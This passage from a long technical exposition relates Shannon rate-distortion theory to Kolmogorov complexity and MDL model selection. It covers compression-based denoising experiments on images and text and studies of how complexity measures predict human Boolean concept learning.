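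That step has a gap because it requires E(x) to be within δ of x, while Shannon's code keeps only the average distortion below δ and may leave some strings much further away. The inequality itself can also fail, as it does for the mixed source. At δ = 1/4, a single reconstruction, all zeros, meets the limit on average distortion, so r^n(1/4) = 0. For a million symbols, the average of r_x(1/4) is half of 189,000 bits, or about 94,000. Δ₁ is too small to cover the difference, because a short program describes this source and Δ₁ grows only like log n.

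The step would be valid if every string had to meet distortion δ separately, but the code would then have to cover strings that the source almost never produces. For stationary ergodic sources, the conclusion still holds asymptotically, since Muramatsu and Kanaya reach it by a different argument.

Grünwald and Vitányi give a version without the gap. They fix the number of bits and average the distortion on both sides. Let D_n(r) be the least average distortion that a code with 2^r reconstructions can achieve. Then, apart from small differences in how one counts program length,

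E d_x(r + e) ≤ D_n(r) ≤ E d_x(r),

where e is roughly the number of bits needed to describe the source, the distortion measure and r. For the right-hand inequality, collect every reconstruction with a program shorter than r bits. There are fewer than 2^r of them, so they form a code that Shannon's definition allows, and its average distortion cannot be below the optimum. For the left-hand one, the best code's reconstructions all have programs of at most r + e bits, so each string can do at least as well with its own best program of that length. No string has to meet a fixed limit on errors. For the mixed source with almost no bits to spend, both sides come to about 1/4.

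The right-hand inequality of Theorem 4 has a sounder proof. By Shannon's coding theorem for exact descriptions, the average program length of the chosen reconstructions is at least H(S), apart from a logarithmic term for marking where programs end. The rate r^n(δ) is at most H(L), the logarithm of the number of available reconstructions. Δ₂ is the difference between these two bounds.

How useful this bound is depends on which reconstructions L covers. Vereshchagin and Vitányi let it cover all strings of length n. For 1,000 fair flips at δ = 0.11, H(L) is then 1,000 bits and H(S) is a little over 500, so the bound shows only that r^n is at most about 1,000. The theorem still holds here because it uses the maximum of r_x, and every record needs close to 500 bits. Taking the maximum does not help with the coin that lands heads one time in five. Shannon's limit for that coin is 222 bits, but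 the maximum still includes strings that look like fair flips and need about 500.

So L should cover only the reconstructions used for typical records. The rare atypical records can share a single reconstruction, which hardly affects the average distortion. Δ₂ then measures how unevenly the source uses the reconstructions. A stationary ergodic source puts nearly all its probability on records that are about equally likely, meaning that their values of log₂(1/p) per symbol nearly agree. For 1,000 flips of the biased coin there are roughly 2^722 such records. The source then uses the reconstructions about evenly, H(S) is close to H(L), and Δ₂ is small compared with n.

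The mixed source's reconstructions have very unequal probabilities. At δ = 1/4, the string of zeros has half of the probability, and about 2^(0.19n) reconstructions of coin records share the other half. H(L) is about 0.19n and H(S) is about half of that, so the difference of 0.094n grows in proportion to the length of the record.

### When a prior supplies the code lengths

In practice nobody can compute the shortest program, so a modeller chooses a prior q over reconstructions, or over the programs that produce them, and takes log₂(1/q) as the description length. The definitions of entropy and mutual information determine how this length relates to Shannon's rate.

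Let p(x̂) be the probability that the encoder stores x̂, averaged over everything the source may emit. The expected description length is

Σ p(x̂) log₂(1/q(x̂)) = H(X̂) + KL(p‖q).

Here KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x̂) log₂(p(x̂)/q(x̂)) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average number of bits lost by using a code designed for q when the outcomes follow p. It is never negative, and it is zero only if q equals p. The entropy splits further into what X̂ reveals about X and what remains uncertain about X̂ for someone who knows X. So

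expected length = I(X;X̂) + H(X̂|X) + KL(p‖q).

Only the first term is Shannon's rate. The second is the number of bits used to store the encoder's random choices, and the third is the number of extra bits caused by a badly matched prior. For a fair coin with 11% of the bits wrong, the terms have the following values, in bits per flip.

| Encoder and prior | I(X;X̂) | H(X̂\|X) | KL(p‖q) | Expected length |
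|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips 11% of bits at random; prior treats 0 and 1 alike | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Flips 11% of bits at random; prior gives 0 a probability of 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 1.32 |
| Picks a centre from the 2^514 that cover 1,000 flips; prior uniform over those centres | 0.51 | 0 | less than 0.01 | 0.51 |
| Picks the same centre; prior uniform over all 1,000-bit strings | 0.51 | 0 | 0.49 | 1.00 |

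The first encoder has the least mutual information that this error rate permits, but its description is twice as long as Shannon's rate. The encoder in the last row is deterministic, but its description is just as long because its prior reserves codewords for reconstructions the encoder never produces. The expected length equals the mutual information only if the encoder is deterministic and the prior matches the reconstructions it produces. The length equals R(D) only if the encoder also has the least mutual information possible at that distortion. The excess from failing each condition is never negative, so a practical description length, averaged over the source, is at least Shannon's rate.

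In Grünwald and Vitányi's statement of Shannon's theorem, the best deterministic codes approach the minimum of I(X;X̂) over all randomised ones as blocks get longer. The restriction to deterministic encoders is severe for a single coin flip, where the encoder can only preserve the flip, at one bit, or ignore it, at zero bits and 50% errors.

Some compression methods deliberately use randomness. *Data Compression with Relative Entropy Coding* (2025) compares deterministic and randomised encoders as the rate falls to zero. In that limit, a deterministic encoder must give every input the same representation, while a randomised one can draw a representation independent of the input. The mutual information is zero in both cases, but a memory that records the random draw has to store all of its bits. A sender and a receiver who share a supply of random numbers can avoid encoding most of those bits,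 because the receiver can regenerate the irrelevant part. The melody learner that Zhou and colleagues simulate also avoids storing random bits, because it makes its guesses at playback and never records them.

Under the Kolmogorov prior q(x̂) = 2^(−K(x̂)), the KL term is at most K(p) plus a constant, where p is the distribution of the reconstructions and K(p) is the length of the shortest program that computes it. This holds whenever a program can compute p, because a description of p followed by a codeword from the best code for p is itself a program for x̂. As records from one source get longer, this bound becomes negligible per symbol, so shortest programs can match Shannon's rate in the long run without anyone choosing a suitable prior by hand. The priors over programs that psychologists use to model people don't have such a bound.

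Program length also includes the bits needed to describe the code itself, which Shannon's rate leaves out. *The Rate-Distortion-Perception Trade-Off with Algorithmic Realism* (Hamdi, Wagner and Gündüz, 2025) shows how large this difference can be in image compression. It requires each reconstruction to be close to the original and to look like a genuine output of the source. It measures realism with a "universal critic", a test closely related to Kolmogorov complexity that is at least as sensitive, up to a constant, as any test a program can carry out. The paper proves that deterministic codes are enough for independent draws from a computable distribution, unless the critic tests an impractically large batch of reconstructions at once. Earlier theory, which compared whole distributions of outputs, required sender and receiver to share large amounts of randomness.

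For the fair coin with 11% errors, the rate in this setting is still half a bit per flip. But the critic accepts a reconstruction only if it looks like a record of fair flips, so its shortest program has about n bits, twice the n/2 bits given by the rate. The two differ because the receiver has the list of reconstructions in advance, and the rate counts only the bits that select one of them. If a single program could generate these lists for all lengths, every reconstruction would have a program of about n/2 bits, and the critic would reject it. The codes in the theorem therefore cannot come from any such program. In the covering argument for 1,000 flips, a short search program does generate the list, so the two measures agree.

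### Where the match gives no guarantee

None of this determines the program length for one short stimulus. For eight coin flips with one error allowed, Shannon's formula gives 3.7 bits. But each reconstruction is within one error of only nine records, the exact match and the eight with one flip changed, so covering all 256 records takes at least 29 reconstructions, and specifying one of 29 takes 4.9 bits. A program must also contain the procedure that turns this number into a reconstruction. If the procedure takes 100 bits, it accounts for nearly the whole length.

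A single stimulus also has no Shannon rate until someone specifies its source. The record 01010101 could come from a fair coin or from a device that always alternates, starting with 0. If one error in eight is allowed, the rate is 3.7 bits for the first source and zero for the second. An experimenter who reports a rate for one melody has therefore assumed a probability distribution over melodies.

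The constants in these theorems can be as large as the effect under study. Grünwald and Vitányi consider a source that emits one complicated string with certainty. Its entropy is zero, but the average program length is the complexity of that string. Their theorem on average complexity still holds because its error term includes the complexity of the source, which here is at least that of the string. Δ₁ also depends on the complexity of the source. Vereshchagin and Vitányi state that Δ₁/n goes to zero, but this holds only if the description of the source remains short compared with n as the records grow.

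A source that changes can violate this condition. Suppose a coin is fair for 500 flips and then lands heads one time in five for the next 500. An observer who treats the record as coming from one steady coin sees 35% heads and estimates an entropy of 934 bits. A program that switches codes halfway needs about 861 bits, plus a few more to specify when to switch. But if the coin's bias keeps changing without a rule, the list of changes grows with the record, and so does the gap the theorem permits between the two curves. The theorems for stationary ergodic sources do not cover such a coin.

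Grünwald and Vitányi call their result a "sanity check". They point out that typical records of simple random sources look like noise and have little in common with the highly structured data, such as music or film, for which they developed the theory of individual curves. The agreement with Shannon shows that program length gives sensible results where a good theory already existed, but it is not evidence that the two measures agree on highly structured data.

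The theorems also place no limit on computing time. The program that covers the space of 1,000 flips has to examine sets of 2^514 centres, which no physical decoder could do. Sow and Eleftheriadis (1998), in *Representing Information with Computational Resource Bounds*, limit the resources of both encoder and decoder and measure information by the length of the shortest program that the decoder can run within its limit.

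## Choosing how much detail to keep

A rate-distortion curve shows the fewest bits needed at each level of error, but it doesn't determine which level to choose. For the eight-note melody with one unexpected note, one listener might store every note, another only the rule, and a third nothing. Sometimes an outside limit, such as the size of a disk, sets the level. MDL works without such a limit by adding the bits needed to describe a reconstruction to the bits needed to correct its errors, and choosing the reconstruction with the smallest total.

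### A two-part code

The simplest form of MDL uses a two-part code. The total length is

L(H) + L(D|H),

where L(H) is the number of bits that describe a hypothesis H, and L(D|H) is the number that describe the data D with the help of H.

Suppose a 64-bit record alternates 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, except for three errors, and the rule "alternate, starting with 0" takes 10 bits to state in some language. The number of errors lies between 0 and 64, so stating it takes log₂ 65, or 6.0 bits. Three errors can fall in 41,664 different ways, and specifying which takes 15.3 bits. The total is 31.4 bits, less than half of the 64 bits needed to write the record out directly.

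A more detailed hypothesis could include one of the errors, as in "alternate, but get the 17th bit wrong". Naming one place out of 64 adds at least 6 bits to the hypothesis. Listing the other two positions then takes 11.0 bits, instead of 15.3 for all three, which saves only 4.4. The total is longer, so MDL keeps the plain rule and treats the three errors as noise. But if the errors fell on the 20th, 40th and 60th bits, the clause "every twentieth bit is wrong" could replace the list of positions, and would be worth adding if it took fewer than 15.3 bits.

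The rule must also save more than the 10 bits it takes to state. With 15 errors the total is 63.2 bits, slightly less than writing the record out literally. With 16 errors the total is 64.8 bits, and writing the record out without the rule is shorter.

### Distortion as a code for errors

Another way to encode the errors is to give them a probability. Suppose that each bit of the record x differs from the reconstruction y with probability ε, independently of the others. If there are k mismatches among n bits, the code length of x given y is

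log₂(1/P(x|y)) = n log₂(1/(1 − ε)) + k log₂((1 − ε)/ε).

The first term is the same for every reconstruction. The second is proportional to the number of mismatches, so it is Hamming distortion in different units. Minimising the two-part length therefore means minimising the length of y plus a constant times the number of mismatches.

At ε = 0.1, the penalty per mismatch is log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, so a detail of y is worth storing if it takes fewer than 3.17 bits for each mismatch it removes. The penalty rises to 6.6 bits at ε = 0.01 and falls to zero at ε = 1/2, where mismatches and matches are equally likely. For a long record of fair coin flips, the reconstructions with the shortest descriptions at each level of distortion lie on Shannon's curve, and a penalty based on ε selects the distortion D = ε.

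In the melody, a wrong note can be any of eleven others, which raises the number of bits added by leaving out a correction to log₂(11 × 9), or 6.6, at ε = 0.1. Storing the correction also took 6.6 bits, so a listener who expects one wrong note in ten saves nothing by remembering the unexpected C. If the listener expects one in a hundred, leaving it out adds 10.1 bits, so the listener should store it.

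Other measures of distortion correspond to other assumptions about noise. Grünwald shows that squared error is the code length for normally distributed noise, apart from a constant. If the noise has standard deviation σ, an outcome that differs from the prediction by σ takes 0.72 more bits to encode than one that matches it, and a difference of 2σ takes 2.9 more bits. Choosing a distortion measure and how many bits each unit of distortion counts for therefore amounts to choosing a model of the noise.

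If nobody knows ε in advance, the description can include it. For the 64-bit record, the best value is 3/64. Encoding the errors with that value takes 17.5 bits, and specifying it among the 65 possible values takes another 6.0. The list of positions was 2.1 bits shorter because it reserves no codewords for records with a different number of errors.

### When errors are not independent noise

The exchange rate depends on the assumption that errors occur independently at a fixed rate. Zhu and Srebro (2025), in *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification*, determine how badly MDL can do without that assumption. Their learner sees m cases with yes-or-no labels and looks for a rule that predicts the labels of new cases. As in the 64-bit example, its code states a rule, the number of wrong labels and their positions.

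If the best available rule is wrong in 10% of cases, one would hope that the learner's error rate approaches 10% as m grows. In the worst case, it instead approaches

1 − 2^(−H(0.1)) ≈ 0.28,

where H is the entropy function from Shannon's coin formula.

This number comes from a counting argument. Listing the best rule's errors takes about 0.47m bits, so MDL ranks any rule that fits all m labels above the best rule if its description is shorter than that. There can be about 2^(0.47m) rules with such short descriptions. A rule that is wrong in 28% of new cases fits all m labels by chance with probability 0.72^m, or about 2^(−0.47m). If the rules make their mistakes independently of one another, some rule of this kind will probably fit all the labels, and MDL will select it. More data does not help, because the number of rules with short enough descriptions grows as fast as the probability of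 a chance fit shrinks.

Grünwald and Langford discovered in 2004 that MDL can fail in this way. Zhu and Srebro also prove that the learner approaches the best rule's error rate if it multiplies the rule's length by a factor that grows like √m. But the weighted sum is then no longer the length of any natural code for the data, so the original reason for the exchange rate no longer applies.

These are worst cases over both data sources and description languages. When one of the hypotheses, including its noise model, generated the data, two-part MDL finds it in the long run for many kinds of models.

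### Codes for whole families of hypotheses

The 10-bit length of the alternation rule was an assumption. Here the conclusion would hold for any length up to 42 bits, but if the hypotheses' total description lengths were closer, using a different language could change which hypothesis came out shortest. Grünwald considers this the main problem with two-part codes. Almost any fixed code for hypotheses works in the long run, but the principle doesn't specify which code to use for small samples.

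Refined versions of MDL do not code the hypothesis separately. They start from a family of hypotheses, which statisticians call a model, such as coins with every possible probability of heads. For any record of tosses, one coin in the family gives the shortest code, but nobody knows which until the record is complete. A code's regret is the number of bits it uses beyond the length of that shortest code.

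No code has zero regret for every record. Such a code would have to give each record the highest probability that any coin in the family gives it. These probabilities add up to more than one, so the code lengths would violate the Kraft inequality. Several codes come close to zero regret.

- A Bayesian mixture averages the probability of the record over all coins, weighted by a prior.
- Normalized maximum likelihood (NML) takes the highest probability that any coin gives the record and divides it by the sum of these highest probabilities over all possible records.
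- A prequential code predicts each toss from the earlier ones and adds up the code lengths of the actual outcomes.

When the model family is countable, a mixture code is never longer than the two-part code with the same prior, because the sum of the weighted probabilities is at least as large as its largest term.

NML has the same regret for every record: the logarithm of the sum it divides by. This is the family's parametric complexity, and it is large when the family can fit many different records well. NML's probabilities add up to one, and no code's can add up to more, so any other code must give some record a lower probability than NML does and have higher regret for that record. NML therefore has the smallest possible worst-case regret.

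After two tails, the observed frequency of heads is zero, so a prequential code based on frequencies alone would need infinitely many bits to encode a head on the third toss. Laplace's rule avoids this by adding one imaginary head and one imaginary tail to the counts. For the sequence tail, tail, head, it gives the outcomes probabilities of 1/2, 2/3 and 1/4, whose product is 1/12, so the code length is 3.6 bits. For coins, this code has exactly the same lengths as the mixture with a uniform prior. Adding half a head and half a tail instead corresponds to Jeffreys' prior and comes closer to NML.

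Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, point out that a prequential code transmits no parameters. The receiver gets the same model by repeating the learning on the data decoded so far, which makes the code practical even for neural networks.

The table below lists the codes' lengths in bits for 100 tosses. Its two-part code first specifies which of the 101 possible frequencies of heads fits best.

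| Heads | Best coin in hindsight | Two-part code | Uniform mixture, or Laplace's rule | Half a head and half a tail | NML |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 72.2 | 78.9 | 75.5 | 75.8 | 75.9 |
| 50 | 100.0 | 106.7 | 103.0 | 103.7 | 103.7 |

NML thus uses 3.7 extra bits because the coin's bias is unknown. This number grows by about half a bit each time the number of tosses doubles.

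NML's guarantee covers only the worst case, and the uniform mixture is shorter in two of the three rows. *Revisiting enumerative two-part crude MDL for Bernoulli and multinomial distributions (Extended version)* (Boullé, Clérot and Hue, 2018) recommends a code that specifies the number of heads and then which sequence with that many heads occurred. For coins, its lengths equal those of the uniform mixture. It is about 0.65 bits shorter than NML on long, balanced records. It is also shorter on average over all possible records, since most of them are nearly balanced.

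Boullé and colleagues show that their code is an NML code for a family whose members each fix the exact number of heads instead of the probability of heads. At 100 tosses, the parametric complexity of that family is 6.7 bits, compared with 3.7 bits for the family of coins. Using NML therefore still requires choosing a family, though not a code for the hypotheses in it.

### What the refined codes add, and where they fail

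Parametric complexity can distinguish between families with the same number of parameters. *Theory as Data Compression* (Cueva, 2026) compares two economic theories of how people value lotteries. Expected utility theory applies a curve to amounts of money, while dual theory applies one to probabilities. In Cueva's versions each has two parameters, but dual theory can fit a much wider range of choices, so its complexity is 7.4 bits, compared with 2.7 for expected utility.

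Cueva simulated 10,000 noisy data sets from each of two theories, expected utility and dual theory, and tested whether various criteria could identify the theory behind them. Each data set contained valuations of 50 lotteries. When expected utility was true, MDL chose it 99% of the time. AIC and BIC, two standard criteria that penalise a theory for its number of parameters, chose it 48% of the time, no better than chance. Cross-validation, which tests each theory's predictions on data held back from fitting, chose it 68% of the time. When dual theory was true, every criterion was right about 99% of the time. One of the two candidates was always true in these simulations, which isn't guaranteed with real data.

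NML is hard to use in practice mainly because it requires a sum over all possible data sets. *Normalized Maximum Likelihood Code-Length on Riemannian Data Spaces* (2025) describes this sum as computationally intractable in general. According to *The Normalized Maximum Likelihood for Regular Non-Smooth Models* (2026), researchers usually avoided it by using an approximation by Rissanen, which is accurate for smooth models and very large samples. A psychologist may have only a few dozen responses from each participant and a model that isn't smooth.

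For some common families, such as normal distributions whose mean could be any number, the sum is infinite. One fix is to state a bound on the mean first and then use NML within that bound. But a code for bounds must give some bounds shorter codewords than others, so it again slightly favors some hypotheses. Comparing infinitely many families also requires a code for the families, which favors some of them for the same reason.

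*Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) builds such preferences into the theory by replacing priors and penalties with more general "luckiness functions", which let a code compress some data better in exchange for compressing other data worse. This makes the preference explicit but doesn't provide a neutral one.

### When only noise is left

For an individual string x, Kolmogorov complexity allows hypotheses of any computable kind and makes precise the idea that a description omits only noise. If the hypothesis is a finite set A that contains x, such as a distortion ball, the two-part description has length C(A) + log|A|, where C(A) is the Kolmogorov complexity of A and log|A| is the number of bits needed to pick x out of A.

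Vereshchagin and Vitányi define the randomness deficiency of x in A as

δ(x|A) = log|A| − C(x|A).

The randomness deficiency of x in A is the number of bits by which the shortest description of x, given A, is shorter than that of a typical member. Suppose x has a million bits, and A contains all strings of that length that differ from strict alternation in 1% of places. Describing a typical member takes about 81,000 bits. If the errors in x fall at random, describing x takes about as many, and the deficiency is close to zero. If every hundredth bit is wrong, a short program can specify x, and the deficiency is nearly 81,000 bits. A large deficiency means that x has a pattern that the hypothesis A doesn't capture.

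Stating A and then picking out x is one way to describe x, so C(x) is at most C(A) + C(x|A), up to a logarithmic term. Rearranging gives

δ(x|A) ≤ C(A) + log|A| − C(x) + O(log n).

If the two-part length is as short as C(x), the deficiency must be close to zero. A set for which this holds is an algorithmic sufficient statistic of x. The simplest such set is the minimal sufficient statistic. It has just enough detail to capture the structure in x, and any further detail would store noise.

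One example is the string with the flat stretch, which is a codeword with a sixth of its bits flipped. For each distortion, the table lists the description length of the simplest reconstruction in bits per symbol, leaving out the error terms.

| Share of wrong bits allowed | Reconstruction | Picking out the original | Total | Deficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 0 | 0.73 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0 |
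| 1/6 | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0 |
| 1/4 | 0.08 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.16 |
| 1/3 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| 1/2 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.27 |

Up to distortion 1/6, the total equals the complexity of the string, so all these reconstructions are sufficient. The simplest of them is the codeword, at distortion 1/6. For a record of fair coin flips, the total is one bit per flip at every distortion, so the minimal sufficient statistic is the set of all strings of that length, which retains only the record's length.

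This method of stopping considers only reconstructions on the curve, which have the fewest errors for their length. Some other reconstruction of the same length might conceivably have more errors but capture a pattern that the most accurate one misses. Theorem 3 of Vereshchagin and Vitányi rules this out, up to logarithmic terms. Let B be any ball that contains x, and let A be the simplest ball of about the same size that contains x. Then

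C(A) + log|A| − C(x) ≤ δ(x|B) + O(log C(B) + log n).

By the previous inequality, the left-hand side is at least the deficiency of x in A, so no ball of that size fits x appreciably better than A does. The same holds if we fix the ball's complexity instead of its size. At any given rate, the reconstruction with the least distortion therefore also fits x best, in that it leaves the least pattern unexplained. Vereshchagin and Vitányi had not expected this to hold for so many kinds of distortion.

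The theorem follows from Theorem 2, which provides a ball that contains x, is as large as B and has complexity at most I(x:B), the information that x and B share. Algorithmic information is symmetric up to a logarithmic term, so I(x:B) is also C(x) − C(x|B), up to that term. Adding log|B| and subtracting C(x) leaves log|B| − C(x|B), the deficiency of x in B.

This suggests a way to remove noise. Suppose random errors flip up to a known share of the bits in a string y, and we see only the result, x. Among the strings within that distance of x, the one with the shortest description very probably differs from x by what looks like pure noise, but it need not be y. If y was a record of coin flips, no method can tell y's own irregularities from the added errors.

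### Tests with a real compressor

de Rooij and Vitányi, in *Approximating Rate-Distortion Graphs of Individual Data*, tested the idea on small images and a piece of text. Since no program computes Kolmogorov complexity, they used the length of a compressed file instead. They wrote their own compressor, a block-sorting one similar to the common program bzip2. It calculates code lengths to a fraction of a bit without producing an actual file.

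Their total has the same parts as the code for the 64-bit record: the compressed reconstruction, the amount of distortion, and the position of the original in a list of all objects at that distortion. The minimal sufficient statistic is the reconstruction with the smallest total.

Finding good reconstructions was the main difficulty. Exhaustive search took hours even for objects that compress to about 25 bits, and a search that accepted only improvements soon reached a candidate it could not improve. De Rooij and Vitányi therefore used a genetic algorithm. It starts from a pool of candidates that includes the input, and repeatedly changes or combines them. Most changes replace a short stretch of a candidate, five bytes on average, with a sample from a simple predictive model of the bytes before it. The algorithm favours a candidate if few others in the pool are both shorter and closer to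 the input. It ran for weeks on the largest objects.

They stopped a run when a night or more of computing had brought little improvement and the pool had matched every good reconstruction they could think of in length and closeness to the input. In the noise-removal tests, these reconstructions included the clean original. Someone with only the noisy version could not compare the pool with the original, and might stop too early.

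The simplest test used a 64-by-64-pixel black-and-white picture of a cross, with 377 of its 4,096 pixels inverted. The noisy picture compressed to 3,178.6 bits. The minimal sufficient statistic took 260.4 bits and differed from the clean cross in 3 pixels. No candidate in the pool was closer to the clean cross, so the method found the right level of detail without using the clean picture.

For comparison, de Rooij and Vitányi applied a naive filter that inverts a pixel if at least five of its eight neighbours have the other colour. It left 40 wrong pixels, nearly all along the edges of the cross, and its output took 669.2 bits. The filter uses only a pixel's immediate neighbours, while a compressor can exploit lines that continue across the whole picture. But the comparison favours the compressor, because the filter is a weak baseline and this compressor is well suited to a cross.

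The experiment also differed from the theory in that the total length rose again as the reconstruction took in more noise. In theory, it stays level once the reconstruction contains all the structure, as in the first three rows of the table for the flat-stretch string. The compressor uses 2,735.7 bits to encode the pattern of inverted pixels alone, although listing their positions takes only about 1,810. Noise therefore takes more bits inside the reconstruction than outside it. For the cross, this inefficiency made the minimum easier to see.

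A greyscale picture of a mouse, 64 by 40 pixels, was compressed from 20,480 bits to 7,995. Its quality suffered noticeably only after the reconstruction had lost more than half of those bits. But the picture contained hardly any noise, so the only sufficient statistic in the pool was the picture itself. Under MDL, all of the detail should therefore be kept, even though a viewer might be content with much less. MDL separates structure from noise, and a learner with little memory may have good reason to discard some of the structure too.

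At equal length, the reconstructions were somewhat closer to the original than those of the image formats JPEG and JPEG2000. De Rooij and Vitányi caution that these formats may be designed for a different measure of distortion, and that they take seconds, while the reconstructions took days or weeks.

**The noisy mouse.** In another test, de Rooij and Vitányi added normally distributed noise to each pixel, with a standard deviation of 8 grey levels on a scale from 0 to 255. The minimal sufficient statistic removed much of the noise but also some of the picture. Subtracting it from the clean image left visible lighter and darker patches. The pool contained a better reconstruction, but it was more complex, and minimizing the total length did not select it. An ordinary blur also came closer to the clean image than the minimal sufficient statistic did, though they had used the clean image to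 choose the amount of blur. They attribute the oversimplification to the compressor. Here too, it needed more bits to encode the noise than a literal code would.

The last object was a 733-character passage from Oscar Wilde's *The Picture of Dorian Gray* with 68 random insertions, deletions and replacements. Distortion was the number of such edits needed to turn one text into another. The compressor also received the rest of the novel's first two chapters, which did not count toward the description length.

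The minimal sufficient statistic had 46 errors. It corrected 26 of the original 68, left 20 as they were, changed 22 into different errors and introduced 4 new ones. Many of the wrong changes produced real words. For example, the damaged forms of "learned" and "course" became "yearned" and "core". A compressor given two chapters can detect common strings of letters, but not what a sentence means.

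The two chapters made the damage much easier to detect. They increased the difference between the damaged and clean passages from 491 bits to 1,489, because they greatly reduced the bits needed to encode the clean passage but not those needed for the random characters.

### How the compressor affects the result

The results of these experiments depend on the choice of compressor, but the theory does not. A compressed length is only an upper bound on complexity, and the bound can be very loose. *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (Hurwitz, Raff and Nicholas, 2026) reports that the common program gzip reduces one gigabyte of Wikipedia to about 323 megabytes, while the best current entry in a compression contest reduces it to about 97, including the size of the program in both cases. Using the gzip figure as an estimate would therefore overstate the text's complexity by a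 factor of more than three.

The noisy cross shows the same problem on a small scale. It takes 4,008 bits with gzip, 3,178.6 with de Rooij and Vitányi's compressor and 2,896 with PPMd, a stronger statistical program. Describing the cleaned-up cross and then listing the wrong pixels takes only about 2,080. (None of these figures includes the decoding program.)

Choosing between two reconstructions means comparing upper bounds on their complexity. If the compressor overestimates the complexity of the simpler one by more, that reconstruction may get the larger bound and be rejected.

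Some of these errors are systematic. At low rates, the mouse turned into an arrangement of rectangles. De Rooij and Vitányi see no real reason why a circle should be more complex than a rectangle, and suspect that their compressor, like most general-purpose ones, handles rectangular shapes better. Someone who used these lengths to measure how simple shapes are for people would predict, because of the file format, that people find rectangles simpler than circles.

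Missing a pattern altogether has a more drastic effect. de Rooij and Vitányi avoided objects such as the binary digits of π, on which they expected their program to do badly. The program would get its shortest total for these digits from a nearly empty reconstruction that treats them all as noise.

Rissanen accepted this consequence for MDL in general. According to Grünwald, he regarded noise as whatever the chosen model fails to compress, and thought it always possible that a different model would reveal structure in it.

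## Experiments on what people learn and remember easily

To test what people find simple, psychologists choose a description language, work out the length of each stimulus's shortest description in it, and measure how well people learn, sort or remember the stimuli. File sizes aren't enough to establish this, because a file compressor may treat rectangles as simpler than circles.

### Learning a species of amoeba

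Feldman (2000), in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, taught people to recognise invented species of amoeba. The amoebas differed in the shape, size, shading and number of their nuclei, each of which had two possible values. Each species was a Boolean concept, meaning it could be defined by combining these values using only "and", "or" and "not". For 10 to 20 seconds, participants saw every possible amoeba on one screen, with the members of the species in the upper half and all the others below. They then classified the amoebas one at a time by pressing a button.

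Feldman's description language consists of formulas that combine features using "and", "or" and "not". The length of a formula is the total number of times features appear in it.

Suppose an amoeba's nucleus can be large or small, dark or light, and round or angular, which gives eight possible amoebas. One species consists of the four with small nuclei. Listing them in full takes four descriptions of three features each, for a length of 12. But these four include every combination of shade and shape, so "small" is enough to describe the species, with a length of 1.

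In a harder species, each member has either none or exactly two of the properties large, dark and round. No feature can be dropped here, because changing any one feature of a member produces a non-member. The shortest formula that Feldman found for this type has a length of 10:

(large and ((dark and not round) or (not dark and round))) or (small and ((dark and round) or (not dark and not round))).

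Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins studied six types of concept in 1961. Every concept with three features and four members belongs to one of the six, apart from relabelling. People learned type I most easily, then type II, then types III, IV and V with about equal difficulty, then type VI. Feldman's description lengths for the six types follow the same order: 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10.

He then tested 41 types, with three or four features, on 215 people. Most types came in two versions, with either the smaller or the larger group of amoebas as the species, which made 76 concepts in total. Performance fell as formulas got longer, and people did better when the species was the smaller group. Together the two factors explained 50% of the variance in performance across the 76 concepts. Goodwin and Johnson-Laird (2013) report in *The acquisition of Boolean concepts* that the choice of version accounted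 for almost 20 of those percentage points. That leaves about 30 for formula length.

Some of the fits within families of concepts were much closer, explaining up to 98% of the variance. But two of the six families contain only three types, and it is easy to fit a line to three points.

The second factor also offers an explanation for the old puzzle of why people learn "a and b" more easily than "a or b", although both formulas have a length of 2. Both separate one of the four combinations of a and b from the other three, but that combination is the only member of "a and b" and the only non-member of "a or b". Feldman therefore attributes the advantage of "and" to a general preference for concepts with few members.

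### Shorter formulas and worse predictions

Some of Feldman's formulas were not the shortest possible. He had shortened them by factoring and similar shortcuts, since finding the true minimum is computationally intractable in general. Vigo (2006), in *A Note on the Complexity of Boolean Concepts*, applied a more thorough procedure based on a standard method of circuit design. For type III, Feldman had the formula

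(not a and not (b and c)) or (a and not b and c),

with a length of 6. But "(not a and not c) or (not b and c)" describes the same four objects with a length of 4.

The corrected lengths for the six types are 1, 4, 4, 5, 6 and 10. People find type II easier than type III, but the two now have the same length. Types III, IV and V have different lengths, although people find them about equally hard. Vigo (2009), in *Categorical invariance and structural complexity in human concept learning*, reports that the published lengths were too long for 9 of the 41 types. *Complexity minimization in rule-based category learning* (2007) revised the entries for 148 of the 253 types in Feldman's later, larger catalogue. Goodwin and Johnson-Laird report that the correct lengths predict people's performance much worse than the original ones do.

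Several rival measures have since been fitted to Feldman's data.

- **Mental models.** Goodwin and Johnson-Laird count the separate possibilities that a learner has to keep in mind after merging those that differ only in an irrelevant feature. "Fever and rash, with a headache" and "fever and rash, without a headache" merge into "fever and rash", which is one model instead of two.
- **Algebraic complexity.** Feldman's later measure breaks a concept down into simpler regularities and gives more weight to those that involve more features.
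- **Structural complexity.** Vigo's measure starts from the share of members that remain members when one feature is reversed. It takes this share for each feature, squares the shares, adds them and takes the square root. The number of members divided by one plus this result is the structural complexity. For "small", the shares are 0, 1 and 1, which gives 4/(1 + √2) = 1.66. For type VI all shares are zero, which gives 4.

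| Type, from easy to hard | Feldman's length | Corrected length | Mental models | Algebraic complexity | Structural complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 1.66 |
| II | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2.00 |
| III | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2.14 |
| IV | 6 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 2.14 |
| V | 6 | 6 | 3 | 0.5 | 2.34 |
| VI | 10 | 10 | 4 | 2 | 4.00 |

Only structural complexity and Feldman's uncorrected lengths give type II a lower value than any of types III, IV and V. But on Feldman's full set of concepts, structural complexity explains about 42% of the variance, algebraic complexity about 50% and the number of mental models 57%. The six classic types are therefore a poor test for choosing between theories.

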